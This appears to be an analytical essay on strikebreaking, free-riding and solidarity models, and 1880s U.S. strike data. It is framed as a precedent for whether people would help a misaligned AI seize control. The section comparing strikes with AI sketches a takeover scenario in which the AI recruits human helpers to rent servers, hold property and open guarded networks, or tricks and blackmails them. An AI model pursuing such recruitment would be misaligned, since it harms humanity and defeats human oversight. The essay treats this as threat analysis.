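# Strikebreaking and Union Solidarity as a Precedent for Siding with a Stronger AI

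## What a strike is and how workers can break it

A strike is a collective refusal to work, usually after talks over a new contract have failed. It lasts until the employer meets the workers' demands or the workers give up. Many strikes are about pay, while others are about hours, safety or making the employer recognise a union, the organisation that bargains for workers as a group. A strikebreaker is anyone who does the strikers' work during the strike, and "scab" is the hostile word for the same person. Unions have long tried to prevent strikebreaking, with methods ranging from cash payments to beatings. That record may be relevant to whether people would knowingly help an artificial intelligence that had turned against human interests if they expected it to win.

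### How a strike puts pressure on an employer

During a strike the employer loses output and profit, the workers lose wages, and much depends on who can hold out longer. On June 23, 1884, nearly 1,800 coal miners in Ohio's Hocking Valley struck against a wage cut. The mine owners expected them to give in soon and did little but wait for two weeks. The miners stayed out for almost ten months before they returned to work on the owners' terms.

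Strikes like this puzzle economists because both sides would have done better to sign the same agreement on the first day. Geraghty and Wiseman (2007), in *Wage Strikes in 1880s America*, explain the Hocking Valley strike and others like it as a "war of attrition", a model that John Maynard Smith devised for animals fighting over territory. In the model, two sides want a prize that only one can have. Both lose something each week they fight, and neither knows exactly how much the other is losing. Each side has a limit on how long it will hold out, and the strike ends when one side reaches its limit.

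How long each side holds out depends partly on the ratio *v* = *V* / *t*, where *V* is the value of the prize and *t* is the cost of fighting for one more unit of time. As a hypothetical example, if a wage demand is worth $60 to a miner over the coming year and each week on strike costs him $10, the prize is worth six weeks of striking. If he finds odd jobs that bring in $5 a week, his loss halves and the same prize is worth twelve weeks. How long he holds out also depends on what he believes about the owner. But under fairly general conditions, a fall in one side's costs lengthens the time that side can be expected to hold out and shortens the other's.

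Strikebreakers weaken a strike by doing some of the work, which reduces the employer's losses and lets the employer wait longer. Strikers who see the work continuing also have less reason to think that waiting will succeed.

Both sides in the 1880s understood this without a formal model. Before the 1881 textile strike in Fall River, Massachusetts, the workers arranged pledges of outside aid, contracted for coal, flour and groceries, and postponed the strike in the hope that cloth prices would rise first. One Ohio mine operator would not have dared to tell his men about a large order, for fear they would strike then. Both sides also bluffed. When railroad coal miners struck at Pittsburgh in 1883, they reported that "everything is going on swimmingly," while the owners claimed not to care how long the strike lasted.

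Bluffing also made strikes hard to settle, because an offer to compromise looked like weakness. During a strike at a New Haven brass foundry in 1886, a union representative went to the manufacturers' association to discuss a compromise. The association's president refused, and the strikers surrendered later that day. Geraghty and Wiseman estimate that on average fewer than nine percent of strikes between 1881 and 1885 ended in compromise. They blame mistrust, the lack of impartial arbitrators and the small surplus to divide, and they note that negotiation became more common afterwards. The pure endurance contest therefore fits that decade better than a modern pay dispute, where the two sides usually have something to split.

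Attrition models also face a theoretical objection. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, a review of the economics of strikes, think these models capture the basic character of a strike as a contest of endurance, but point out that they generally have infinitely many equilibria (stable pairs of strategies), with no obvious way to choose among them. Geraghty and Wiseman answer that only one equilibrium remains if there is some chance that a side will never yield. That chance was small but real in the 1,108 strikes they studied, since the employer permanently replaced every striker in 11 of them.

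### The picket line and the two kinds of strikebreaker

Strikers usually post pickets, people who stand at the entrance to the workplace and try to turn others away by persuading or sometimes frightening them. The pickets form the picket line, and anyone who goes past them to work has crossed it. Pickets also see who goes in, so the strikers can retaliate later if they want to. At Fall River the organisers watched the mill and sent notices to every city where factories made the same cloth, warning workers there to stay away.

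Those measures concerned different people. A crossover is a member of the striking workforce who returns to work during the strike or who never left. A replacement worker is an outsider the employer hires to do a striker's job, either for the length of the strike or permanently.

Both kinds of strikebreaker appear in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Independent Federation of Flight Attendants* (1989). The airline's flight attendants struck on March 7, 1986, after two years of failed bargaining. Over the next 72 days, TWA kept flying with about 1,280 crossovers and about 2,350 new hires, about half of them hired in the first few days. When the union offered to return without conditions, about 5,000 attendants were still on strike. TWA took back 197 of them at first, and two years later it had reinstated a little over 1,100.

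Roughly one in five attendants had crossed the picket line, and TWA had given them good reason to. The airline assigned posts by seniority, so the longest-serving attendants held the most desirable bases, such as Los Angeles and San Francisco. Before and during the strike, TWA announced that it would fill strikers' posts with people who were working, and that they would keep those posts when the strike ended. Senior attendants could therefore keep their places by staying at work or coming back, while junior ones could gain places that senior strikers had left empty. The offer was worth most to those who took it early, before the vacancies were filled.

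The union conceded that it could not force out the permanent replacements, but argued that it could force out crossovers because the airline's promise to them would leave lasting resentment within a single workforce. The Court disagreed, six to three. The majority held that crossovers had used a legal right not to strike, and that the pull of the airline's promise was simply an effect of its lawful economic power. The legal scholar Larson called the decision "a fundamental blow to collective bargaining" in an article also titled *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Independent Federation of Flight Attendants*.

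A union has more influence over crossovers than over replacement workers, because crossovers belong to the workforce and often to the union. They may want strike pay or fear a fine or expulsion, and they will have to work beside the strikers again. A replacement worker may come from another city and have no ties to the union. The union cannot threaten such a person with expulsion, so it has to warn them off beforehand, stop them at the gate, or get a law that forbids the employer to hire them.

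### In what sense the employer is stronger

The employer can usually go longer without the strikers' work than the strikers can go without their wages. An official at a Chicago iron mill remarked in 1883 that "a few months of enforced idleness" was a severe trial for most workmen. The employer can also try to end the labour shortage by hiring other workers, while the strikers cannot find another employer in the same plant.

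Courts also treated some early strikes as criminal conspiracies, and governments sent police or troops against others. In the thirteen states that Geraghty and Wiseman examined, the date when unions became legal ranged from 1869 to 1900 or later, so some strikers in the 1880s belonged to unions with no legal standing.

An employer with this much behind it may actually want a strike, and Chun and colleagues show why in a small model. Suppose that a union which loses a strike dissolves, so that the employer never has to bargain again. In every round of bargaining the union spends *e*<sub>u</sub> and the firm *e*<sub>f</sub> on being ready for a fight. A strike costs each of them a further *C*. The union wins with probability λ, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight that both sides put on the next round compared with this one. Peaceful bargaining can last only if

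2*C* ≥ δ(1 − λ)(*e*<sub>u</sub> + *e*<sub>f</sub>) / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side is larger when the union is weaker. If δ is 0.9 and the joint cost of readiness is 1 (again, invented figures), it is 1.8 for a union with an 80 percent chance of winning and 4.5 for one with an even chance. If a strike would cost the two sides a combined 3, they settle in the first case and fight in the second. Dissolution is an extreme assumption, but the result only requires that a defeat today worsens the loser's chances tomorrow. The probability λ reflects legal and public support as well as money, so courts and newspapers can affect it.

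However much an employer has saved, it still needs the work done. Some firms can live off their capital for months, while others lose their customers to a competitor in weeks, and Chun and colleagues doubt that anyone can say in general which side loses more. How vulnerable an employer is depends on replaceability, meaning how easily and cheaply it can get the withheld work from someone or something else. Some employers could hire replacements but could not easily find skilled miners or ironworkers. In the Hocking Valley, the mine owners brought in strikebreakers who produced less than half the normal output, and after the costs of recruiting, transporting, guarding and training them, the owners made no profit. At an iron mill in Scotdale, Pennsylvania, unskilled recruits wasted so much material and damaged so much equipment that people began calling the place "Scrapdale."

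### Free riding and defection

A free rider benefits from a shared gain without helping to achieve it. Workers can free ride on a strike because a wage rise normally goes to everyone in the workplace, including those who paid no dues and never stood on a picket line. One person's contribution hardly changes the result, so each worker can reason that the others will manage without them. The economist Mancur Olson based a general theory of groups on this gap between private and common interest.

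A striker who stays at home and leaves the picketing to others is free riding, but still withholds their labour from the employer. Crossing the picket line goes further, because it gives the employer that labour when the employer most wants it. Workers who cross also keep earning wages, and they will probably get the pay rise too if the strike succeeds anyway. This is defection, which means leaving one's own side to help its opponent for personal gain.

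Not every strikebreaker is a defector in that sense. Some crossovers think the strike is wrong, or never agreed to it. A replacement worker from another town was never on the strikers' side, unless one counts all workers as one side, as many unionists did, which is part of why they hated strikebreakers so much. The distinction matters both for judging strikebreakers and for predicting what they will do, since a payment or a threat may sway someone who is after a gain but not someone with a principled objection.

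Unions responded with selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. One was compulsory membership. In a closed shop, the employer could hire only union members, while in a union shop it could hire anyone, but new employees then had to join or pay dues. Unions also saved part of their dues in strike funds, which paid members some money during a strike so that hunger would not force them back to work. Workmates and neighbours shunned those who crossed the picket line and made their lives miserable. Violence, or the fear of it, also deterred workers from crossing. In addition, unions sought laws against the use of replacement workers, which restrict the employer rather than the individual worker's choice.

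### The comparison with AI

A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system became capable enough to contend with people for control, it might still need them, at least at first, to rent servers, hold property in their own names, let it into a guarded network, or keep quiet about what they had noticed. It could trick or blackmail some of these helpers, but the comparison with strikebreaking concerns those who know what they are helping and help because they expect it to win and reward them.

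Their position resembles that of a junior flight attendant in the spring of 1986. If she thought the strike would fail whatever she did, she would expect to lose a good job by holding out and save nobody. The more of her colleagues reasoned the same way, the more likely the strike was to fail. The AI corresponds to the employer, and people who refuse to help it correspond to the strikers. Every human helper is a kind of crossover, because everyone belongs to the threatened group, and the nearest thing to a replacement worker would be another machine.

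This comparison is separate from the familiar dispute over employers who adopt AI. When a company wants software to do its staff's work, the opponent is still a human employer and the software is equipment, so an employee who agrees to use it has not sided with an AI against other people. Machines that do strikers' work are relevant here only as evidence of how easily strikers can be replaced.

This argument by analogy needs testing. Strike records show how people behaved toward employers, so they can suggest what to look for with an AI but cannot prove anything about it. Some differences are already clear. Strikers belong to an organisation that has voted to strike and called on them to stay out, whereas humanity has no such organisation and has held no such vote. Pickets can see who walks through a gate, but a person could help an AI from home without being seen. The reward is also less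 certain. TWA still needed flight attendants after the strike, and the courts let those who had crossed the picket line keep the posts it had promised them. An AI that had defeated everyone might have no further use for its helpers, and they would have no court to enforce its promises.

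## Models of a worker's choice between striking and crossing

Mancur Olson thought the free-rider problem explained strikebreaking, so the puzzle for him was why large strikes hold at all. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he pointed out that strikers earn nothing during a strike, while the shortage of labour tends if anything to raise wages for those who keep working. "All the economic incentives affecting individuals" therefore favour crossing, even for a worker who badly wants the strike to succeed.

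Olson thought that large unions lasted mainly because of coercion. Unions began in small workplaces, in trades such as printing and shoemaking, where each member's contribution counted for more and the union was also a social club. They grew into lasting national organisations by making membership compulsory and by using picket lines that people were afraid to cross. Olson admitted that compulsion cannot explain the first unions, because workers have to organise before they can enforce a rule. But a small union formed without compulsion could introduce it and then grow. Violence was worst when a union first tried to organise a firm. If the union won, workers who had seen the hazards of "scabbing" soon made a habit of respecting the picket line.

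Some unions also offered private benefits. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid its members sickness and retirement benefits, and American railroad unions insured men whom many commercial insurers would not cover. Olson found only a few large unions that had survived mainly by offering such benefits. About 95 percent of unionised American workers in his day worked under arrangements that made it very hard to avoid union membership.

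Olson also noticed that often fewer than 5 percent of members came to union meetings, yet workers voted overwhelmingly for compulsory membership. When American law required secret ballots on compulsory membership, unions won 97 percent of them over four years. Olson considered this behavior rational, like voting for higher taxes and then paying as little as the law allows. The ballots fit his theory, but they would also fit workers who were happy to contribute as long as they were sure everyone else would.

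### A worked example

Suppose that 100 workers are considering a strike. Striking would cut each worker's pay by $2,000, victory is worth $6,000 to each of them, and every striker adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning. If all 100 strike, their chance of winning is 50 percent, so each has an expected gain of $1,000 ($3,000 minus the lost pay). A worker who crosses while the other 99 strike lowers the chance of winning to 49.5 percent but loses no pay, so his expected gain is $2,970.

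Striking would cost the worker $2,000 and raise his own expected gain by $30, so he is $1,970 better off crossing. Striking would also raise everyone else's expected gain by $30, for a total of $3,000 across the group, but he gets only his own share. The $1,970 difference is the same whether 99 others strike or none do, so learning his colleagues' plans won't change his decision. If all 100 reason like this, nobody strikes and each gives up an expected $1,000.

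Strike pay of $1,200 would reduce a striker's loss to $800 and the advantage of crossing to $770. A $770 penalty would eliminate that advantage, whether it was a fine or unpleasantness that a worker would pay $770 to avoid. But strike pay comes from dues, and each worker would prefer that the others pay them, so a strike fund partly moves the free-rider problem from the strike to the earlier collection of dues.

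The example also illustrates Olson's point about small groups. If there were only two workers and each raised the strike's chance of success by 25 percentage points, striking would cost a worker $2,000 and bring him an expected gain of $1,500. He would still prefer to cross, but a penalty of $500 would stop him, compared with $1,970 in the larger group.

Olson's model assumes that every striker adds the same small amount to the chance of victory and that workers care only about money. Economists have since proposed models that change one assumption or the other.

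### British unions without closed shops

In *The free rider problem and a social custom model* (1985), Booth objected to Olson's view on the grounds that parts of British industry had high union membership but few closed shops. She cited an estimate that closed shops covered only a quarter of British employees, and that about 19 percent of workers in areas with high membership were outside them. Neither figure gives her objection much support. A quarter of all employees might still be a large share of union members. And if 19 percent of workers in the high-membership areas were outside closed shops, about four in five were inside them, which fits Olson's view better than Booth's.

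Olson could also have replied that counting closed shops misses much of the compulsion. He quoted Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who studied British unions around 1900 and wrote that a non-union riveter could no more find work in a Tyneside shipyard than take a house in Newcastle without paying the property tax. The Webbs called this a "silent and unseen, but absolutely complete compulsion," and Olson believed that it was still silent and unseen in 1960s Britain. He mentioned similar pressure in American workplaces that had neither a closed shop nor a union shop.

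This reply makes the theory hard to refute if every snub counts as coercion. It also doesn't explain why workers disapprove of those who don't join, or when their disapproval is strong enough to matter.

Booth also objected that coercion requires paying enforcers, which brings back the free-rider problem. Booth's objection to private benefits was that a union that sells insurance and spends part of the premiums on bargaining can lose its customers to a company that sells the same insurance without the bargaining. The benefit has to be something that only the union can supply, and Booth suggested the reputation of not being a "scab."

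### The social custom model

Booth took the idea from the economist George Akerlof, who argued in 1980 that people obey a custom partly because breaking it damages their reputation. The damage is greater when more people keep the custom. Since Booth assumed that all workers were identical, her model had only two stable outcomes, in which either everyone belonged to the union or nobody did. Naylor (1989), in *Strikes, Free Riders, and Social Customs*, applied Akerlof's model to strikes and showed that partial support could also be stable, though he did not claim to have a general theory of strikes.

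Naylor (1989), in *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action*, set out a general version. If μ is the share of workers who take part, worker *i* receives

*w* − *d* + ε<sub>i</sub>μ for striking, and *w* for crossing.

Here *w* is the value of what the strike wins, which no single worker can affect, and *d* is what a worker personally loses by striking. The term ε<sub>i</sub> measures how much worker *i* cares about reputation. Worker *i* strikes if ε<sub>i</sub> ≥ *d*/μ. The mathematics is the same whether ε<sub>i</sub>μ represents respect for strikers or shame for crossers.

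The earlier example of 100 workers illustrates this if *d* stays at $2,000 and ε is spread evenly from zero to $12,500. Even if everyone starts out on strike, 16 percent of the workers care too little about reputation and cross. With 84 percent still out, a striker's reputation is worth a little less, so a few more workers cross, bringing the total to 19 percent. Each further round of departures is smaller, and support settles at 80 percent.

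In general, when ε is spread evenly up to a maximum *E*, support balances where

μ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4*d*/*E*)).

With these numbers, the two solutions are 80 percent support, at which the strike can last, and 20 percent, which is a tipping point. If support falls below 20 percent, too few strikers are left for their good opinion to be worth $2,000 to the next person, and the strike dissolves. Zero support is also stable, because nobody wants to strike alone. The same workers, with the same pay and loyalties, can therefore end up with either a solid strike or no strike.

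| Private cost of striking | Support settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| $800 (the union gives strikers $1,200) | 93% | 7% |
| $2,000 | 80% | 20% |
| $3,200 (the employer gives crossers $1,200) | 0% | none |

The bottom row shows how suddenly a strike can fail. Once *d* exceeds a quarter of *E*, or $3,125 here, no level of support can last. An employer who offers $1,200 to everyone who comes to work reduces support from 80 percent to nothing. If the strike starts at full strength, 26 percent cross at first, and the total then rises to 34, 39, 42 and 44 percent. The return to work slows as it nears half the workforce and may seem to have stopped, but then it speeds up until nobody is left on strike.

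The invented figures also show that in this model a strike depends on workers valuing their reputation highly. The worker who cares most about it values the respect of a fully striking workforce at more than six times the pay he loses, and if that highest value were below $8,000, the strike could not hold at all. Such high values may be plausible in a mining village, where a man's workmates are also his neighbours, but are less so in a city. Naylor expected more solidarity among coal miners than among farmworkers, who had closer ties to people outside their trade.

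Naylor also considered the case where crossers approve of one another. Strikers then have to outnumber crossers for reputation to favour the strike, and the condition becomes ε<sub>i</sub> ≥ *d*/(2μ − 1). With the numbers above, no strike would survive. Even a small group of friends who approve of crossing could do the union a lot of damage.

Some workers would feel guilty about crossing no matter what others did. Naylor followed Akerlof in separating believers in the custom, who lose *g* by breaking it, from non-believers, who lose a smaller amount *h*. A believer strikes if ε<sub>i</sub> ≥ (*d* − *g*)/μ. With both kinds of worker, support can settle anywhere within a range, so it can remain lower than it might have been. Workers who would strike alone are especially valuable, because others will follow if there are enough of them to pass the tipping point.

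The model takes the custom as given. Naylor suggested that a union might begin by offering private benefits worth more than its dues, as the Engineers did. Everyone would join for the benefits, and far-sighted leaders could teach them loyalty before higher wages became the union's main purpose. He thought it was up to social psychology to explain why workers would accept the lesson.

### How a few returns start a general return

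Each worker in Naylor's model strikes only if enough others do. A worker with an ε of $4,000, for instance, stays out as long as at least half the workforce does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had based a theory on such thresholds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of other people who must do something before that person will do it too.

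Take ten strikers and list how many others must have gone back to work before each will return:

0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9.

The worker with a threshold of 0 goes back on his own. His return brings back the worker with a threshold of 1, and those two bring back both workers with a threshold of 2. With four at work, the fifth returns, then the sixth, and so on until the picket line is empty. Half of these workers would have stayed out until at least five others had gone in.

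Suppose that a friend persuades the worker with a threshold of 1 to wait until three others have returned. The list is now

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9,

and only one person goes back. The workforce is hardly more loyal than before, but nine people are on strike instead of none. The employer can undo this by buying a single worker. If it pays the most loyal striker, the one with a threshold of 9, to come in, two people are at work and the whole return starts again.

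An average of the workers' attitudes can be a very poor guide to whether a strike will hold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) explains this with Granovetter's example of two imaginary groups of 100, in which each person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins. In the first group, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, and everybody ends up taking part. The second group is identical except that the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, and only one person acts. A wave reaches the whole group only if, at every number *L* from zero up to one less than the group's size, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or below.

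Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko let each simulated person occasionally act too early or too late, and let people drop out again. A little of this randomness made the group's behaviour more predictable, because one person's mistake often kept the wave going past a small gap. The effect was stronger in large groups. A union that relies on a lucky gap in a big workforce is probably taking more of a risk than the list of ten suggests, since a worker may go in one morning for reasons no one could have foreseen.

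Who knows whom also matters. During a strike at a forest-products factory, the company hired the researcher Judd Michael to map the contacts among its workers. Two union negotiators had failed to persuade the others to accept the company's new pay package. Michael advised managers to talk instead to two men, Bob and Norm, who had contacts in all three of the factory's social groups, and the strike soon ended. Simko and Csermely (2013), in *Nodes having a major influence to break cooperation define a novel centrality*, simulated the strike with workers who copied whichever contact was doing best. Everyone followed in 100 percent of the runs when Bob and Norm gave up the strike first, but in only 8 percent when the two negotiators did. The result shows that position can matter a great deal, but not how much it usually does, because this was a single strike with a known ending and Simko and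 Csermely used a milder temptation to defect than in their other simulations.

### Strikes as coordination games

In a coordination game, each person wants to do what the others do. Calvete and Griebeler (2025), in *Union strikes as coordination games*, start with two workers who want a wage rise worth *w*. Striking costs each of them *g*, and the strike succeeds with probability *P*<sub>1</sub> if one of them strikes and *P*<sub>2</sub> if both do. They argue that when *P*<sub>2</sub>*w* > *g* > *P*<sub>1</sub>*w* there are two stable outcomes, one in which both workers strike and one in which neither does.

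That condition is too weak, because a worker can also cross while the other strikes and still expect to gain *P*<sub>1</sub>*w*. Striking together is stable only if (*P*<sub>2</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>)*w* ≥ *g*. In the two-worker version of the earlier example, one striker has a 25 percent chance of winning and two have a 50 percent chance. These odds meet Calvete and Griebeler's condition, yet each worker still gains $500 by crossing. If a lone striker had only a 5 percent chance, the second striker would add $2,700 to his own expected gain at a cost of $2,000, so neither worker would want to cross. A strike therefore becomes a problem of trust rather than free riding when a partial strike has almost no chance of winning and a full strike has a much better one.

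The main model has a large workforce. The strike succeeds if the share of workers who join is at least θ, the employer's capacity to resist. Nobody knows θ exactly, and each worker forms a slightly different impression of it from what happens on the shop floor. The union imposes a penalty *k* on those who did not join if the strike succeeds, but not if it fails, because too many workers will then have crossed for the union to punish them all.

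When *p* is a worker's estimate of the chance of victory, striking is worth *pw* − *g* and crossing is worth *p*(*w* − *k*). These are equal when *p* = *g*/*k*. The wage rise cancels out, because strikers and crossers both receive it. If everyone knew θ, a full strike and no strike could both be stable. The private errors rule this out. Workers with a very encouraging impression of the employer's weakness will strike whatever the others do, which encourages people with a slightly less rosy view, while pessimism spreads in the same way from the other end. They meet at one cut-off, and the strike then beats any employer whose resistance is no higher than

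θ* = (*k* − *g*)/*k*.

If striking costs $2,000 and the penalty is $4,000, θ* is one half, so the strike succeeds against an employer who would give in to half the workforce but not against one who would hold out against 60 percent. Strike pay of $1,200 raises θ* to 0.8. Without strike pay, the union would need a $10,000 penalty to get the same result. A penalty of $2,000 or less achieves nothing, because the worker pays it only if the strike succeeds. In Olson's setting, $1,970 was enough because the worker was certain to pay it.

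The strength of the union's threat therefore depends heavily on when it punishes crossers. If pickets could punish them whether the strike won or lost, crossing would be worth *pw* − *k*, and a worker would strike whenever *k* exceeded *g*, however unlikely he thought a win was. The violent picket lines Olson described punished crossers during the strike, before anyone knew who would win. A union that can punish crossers only afterwards has a weaker threat, and that threat is weakest when the strike is going badly.

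Calvete and Griebeler also conclude that unions should spend money on keeping workers informed, since uncertainty hinders strikes. This does not follow from their solution, because θ* does not depend on how accurate the workers' impressions are. Better information would change which workers strike, but not which employers they could beat. They are right that each further increase in the penalty helps less.

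### Identification with the union

Workers may also strike because they identify with the union. Chun and colleagues model this with two identities. An individualist gets the wage *w* plus *am*, where *m* is the satisfaction of not being tied to others and *a* is how much the worker values it. For some workers, *a* is negative. Someone who identifies with the union gets *w* + *s*, where *s* is the satisfaction of solidarity. Workers side with the union when their *a* is low.

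A strike can change how solidarity feels. Let it be worth *s*<sub>h</sub> after a victory and *s*<sub>l</sub> after a defeat, and let λ be the chance of winning. If the strike leaves the expected wage exactly where it was, union supporters still prefer to strike when

*s* < λ*s*<sub>h</sub> + (1 − λ)*s*<sub>l</sub>.

If solidarity is worth $500 in quiet times, $2,000 after a victory and $400 after a defeat, its expected value in a strike with an even chance of winning is $1,200. The union's supporters would therefore strike for no extra money. The higher payoff also attracts undecided workers, whose support raises the chance of victory and makes joining even more attractive. Chun and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

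They offer the model as a preliminary one, and it leaves out the choice that matters most for strikebreaking, which is whether to work while others strike. Its union supporters only compare a strike with no strike. To model crossing, one would have to assume that a person who crosses can no longer feel like a union man or woman. A worker in Olson's example who valued that feeling at more than $1,970 would then stay out even if nobody would see him cross, because he would know it himself.

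### Where the models disagree

In Olson's account, a worker who hears that others have crossed has no new reason to follow them, as long as pay and penalties stay the same. In the worked example, the gain from crossing is always $1,970. If strikers do go back in waves with no change in what they stand to gain or lose, Olson's account is missing something. His theory also says a large union needs compulsion or private benefits to keep its members, so one that kept them for decades with neither would be strong evidence against it. The custom and identity models can explain such a union, since respect or solidarity could hold it together. Calvete and Griebeler are closer to Olson on this point, because strikes in their main model fail unless the penalty for crossing exceeds the cost of striking.

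History matters only in the custom model. After the employer's $1,200 bonus has emptied the picket line, withdrawing the bonus does not bring anyone back, because support is now below the tipping point. In Calvete and Griebeler's large-workforce model, by contrast, the same strike called again under the old conditions would do as well as before. The custom model also implies that two workplaces with identical wages and workers could differ for years because one once had a successful strike.

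If workers' main difficulty is coordination, their choices should depend heavily on how strong they think the employer is. Of two equally loyal workers, one might cross because she has seen a full warehouse and expects the employer to hold out. Surprisingly, the size of the wage demand should not affect who crosses, and threats of later punishment should stop deterring workers from crossing once the strike looks likely to fail.

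The identity model is the only one of the four in which a strike changes what workers want. If the model is right, more workers will feel attached to the union after a strike, perhaps even a failed one, and some will be willing to strike even when they expect no financial gain.

The models also differ on who would cross first. Olson's points to workers who lose the most pay or are hardest to punish, Naylor's to those who care least about their workmates' opinion, Calvete and Griebeler's to pessimists, and Chun and colleagues' to individualists. A strike by a few hundred professional football players comes close to testing the prediction about pay, because each player's salary and date of return are known, but these data don't measure loyalty or pessimism.

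## Strike records from the 1880s and the effect of strikebreakers

The first large body of evidence covers whole strikes rather than the single worker's choice modeled in the previous section. In 1886, the U.S. Bureau of Labor began collecting records of every strike in the country since the start of 1881. Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022) used these records in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* to estimate how much strikebreakers reduced the chance of winning a strike and how much solidarity raised it.

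### How federal agents gathered the data

The bureau's agents made a list of strikes from newspapers and trade journals. They then visited every place on the list and interviewed employers and workers, and sometimes journalists or other outsiders. In each place they also asked about strikes the newspapers had missed. For each strike they noted the dates, the cause, the number of strikers, wages before and after, each side's losses, any union involvement and the number of new employees. The bureau later excluded strikes that lasted less than a day.

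The head of the bureau believed that this was close to a complete count. Bittarello (2019), in *Essays on Labor History*, transcribed all the strike tables and was less sure. An earlier check of local newspapers in Terre Haute, Indiana, had found at least twice as many strikes as the bureau recorded, and the missing strikes seemed more often to be short or without union backing. Bittarello searched newspapers from the first half of 1881 and found six missing strikes in Chicago, where the bureau had recorded 46, and three in Milwaukee, where it had recorded three.

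He also points out that when a strike covered many workplaces and ended differently in some of them, the bureau split it into several rows. The tables for 1881 to 1886 therefore have 5,407 rows but only 3,902 strikes. Isaac and colleagues report 4,528 strikes from 17 northeastern and midwestern states, more than the bureau counted in the whole country, so they must have counted some large strikes several times. They allowed for similar outcomes within an industry, which removes much of the false precision caused by the repeated counting, but the split strikes still carry extra weight.

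### What helped and hurt strikers

The agents recorded whether strikers won all, some or none of their demands. Isaac and colleagues counted the first two outcomes as success, and by that definition about 53 percent of the strikes succeeded. Only 8 percent were partial victories, so including them makes little difference. *Strikes as Sequences of Interaction* (Biggs 2002) gives a higher figure of 62 percent for 1881 to 1890, but that is a share of workplaces rather than strikes. Biggs also notes that employers often took back their concessions some months later, so success here means only that the strikers had won something by the time the strike ended.

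To isolate the effect of strikebreakers, Isaac and colleagues compared strikes that were similar in year, industry, length, average daily wage (a rough measure of skill), and the employer's losses relative to the strikers'. They also separated strikes over pay from strikes over control of the workplace, such as those for union recognition, which employers resisted harder. The state and the share of women in the workforce made no difference, so they left both out.

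| Feature of the strike | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| The employer hired replacements | down about 33 percentage points |
| A union backed the strike | up about 14 points |
| Less than 98 percent of the workforce joined | down about 8 points |
| Less than half of the workforce joined | down about 11 points |

Employers hired replacements in about 40 percent of the strikes, and more than two thirds of those strikes failed. Since 53 percent of all the strikes succeeded, about two thirds of the strikes without replacements must have succeeded. The gap in success rates was therefore about as large before Isaac and colleagues adjusted for anything as it was after.

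Financial help from outside and the spread of a strike to several firms also improved the strikers' chances. But on these estimates, replacements reduced those chances about as much as a union, a full turnout, outside money and support at other firms together raised them.

In at least half of the strikes, 98 percent or more of the workforce stopped work. Yet 42 percent of the strikes that everyone joined still failed. (Another figure in the article implies a failure rate of 47 percent, but that is hard to reconcile with an overall success rate of 53 percent, since less united strikes did worse.) So a strike could fail even if no worker crossed the picket line. If the same were true of people refusing to help an AI, their unity would not be enough when the AI could get the work done elsewhere.

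Unions had some influence over replacements who lived nearby. Employers facing a union were about 9 percentage points less likely to hire local replacements, but no less likely to bring in workers from elsewhere. Imported replacements cost employers about two and a half times as much as local ones and did about the same damage to the strike.

Solidarity probably helped strikers partly by keeping local replacements away. That would explain why the estimated benefits of solidarity shrank when Isaac and colleagues added replacements to their calculations. They concluded instead that replacements weakened solidarity, but they found no sign that a union or a high turnout helped less in strikes with replacements than in strikes without them.

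They also report that wages were about 19 percent lower on average when employers used replacements, and offer this as evidence against Olson's claim that wages hold steady or rise for those who keep working. But Olson was writing about pay during a strike, while the bureau recorded wages before and after it. When workers strike against a wage cut and lose, wages will be lower afterwards whether or not the employer used replacements.

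### Where employers could find replacements

In *Strikebreaking and the Labor Market in the United States, 1881-1894*, Rosenbloom (1998) studied over 2,000 strikes from the same bureau's records. By his counts, which Isaac and colleagues cite, employers hired more than half a million replacements in the last decades of the century, about one for every nine strikers. More than 40 percent of the replacements came from outside the community where the strike took place.

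Employers did not use replacements more often in bad times, even though more people were looking for work. Region and city size also made little difference, although employers in smaller cities and outside the Northeast brought in more people from elsewhere. Industry mattered much more. Rosenbloom's estimates, which Bittarello reprints, put the use of replacements 18 percentage points lower in mining and 12 points lower in construction than in his comparison group, but 18 points higher in printing. Bittarello repeated the analysis with nearly 16,000 records and found the same pattern for all three industries.

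The sociologist Howard Kimeldorf argued in 2013 that American unions took root in the industries where strikers were hardest and most expensive to replace. A mine owner in a remote valley might have to recruit people from another state, pay their fares and house them. Miners could therefore win strikes that factory workers would lose, which gave their young unions a chance to grow.

Mining fits this argument well, but it also fits Naylor's idea that miners stuck together because their workmates were their neighbours. Both explanations depend on the isolation of the mining village, which made replacements expensive and a bad reputation hard to escape, so it is hard to separate them by comparing industries. Printing is harder for Kimeldorf to explain, because printers were among the first American workers to organise and yet their employers replaced them unusually often. Perhaps newspaper owners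 hired whoever they could find because they couldn't sell a paper a day late, but then the urgency of the work would matter as well as the cost of replacing the workers.

### Did replacements cause the defeats?

Employers chose when to hire replacements, and may have done so mainly where they already expected to win. Isaac and colleagues assume that an employer hired replacements when they cost less than the lost output and the strikers' demands combined. Employers would then have used replacements most often where they were easy to find, which is also where strikers already had the least power. The average wage doesn't fully measure that power, because a skilled man could be well paid and still have a hundred others like him looking for work in the same city.

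The bias could also run the other way. An employer that was losing customers and close to giving in might have hired replacements in desperation. The strikers would then have had an unusually good chance of winning if no replacements had been hired, and 33 points would understate the replacements' effect.

Bittarello's work on unions shows how far a simple comparison can mislead. Strikes with union backing succeeded 12 percentage points more often than similar strikes without it, close to the estimate by Isaac and colleagues. But workers with a union behind them may have taken on stronger employers, in which case this comparison understates the effect of union backing. To correct for this, Bittarello used the locations of local branches of the Knights of Labor, the leading labour organisation of the decade. A nearby branch made union backing more likely, but he argues that its location had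 little to do with how winnable the local strikes were, because the Knights' organisers earned a commission for each new branch and went where they could find recruits. He estimated that union backing raised the chance of success by 31 points, from a baseline of 40 percent.

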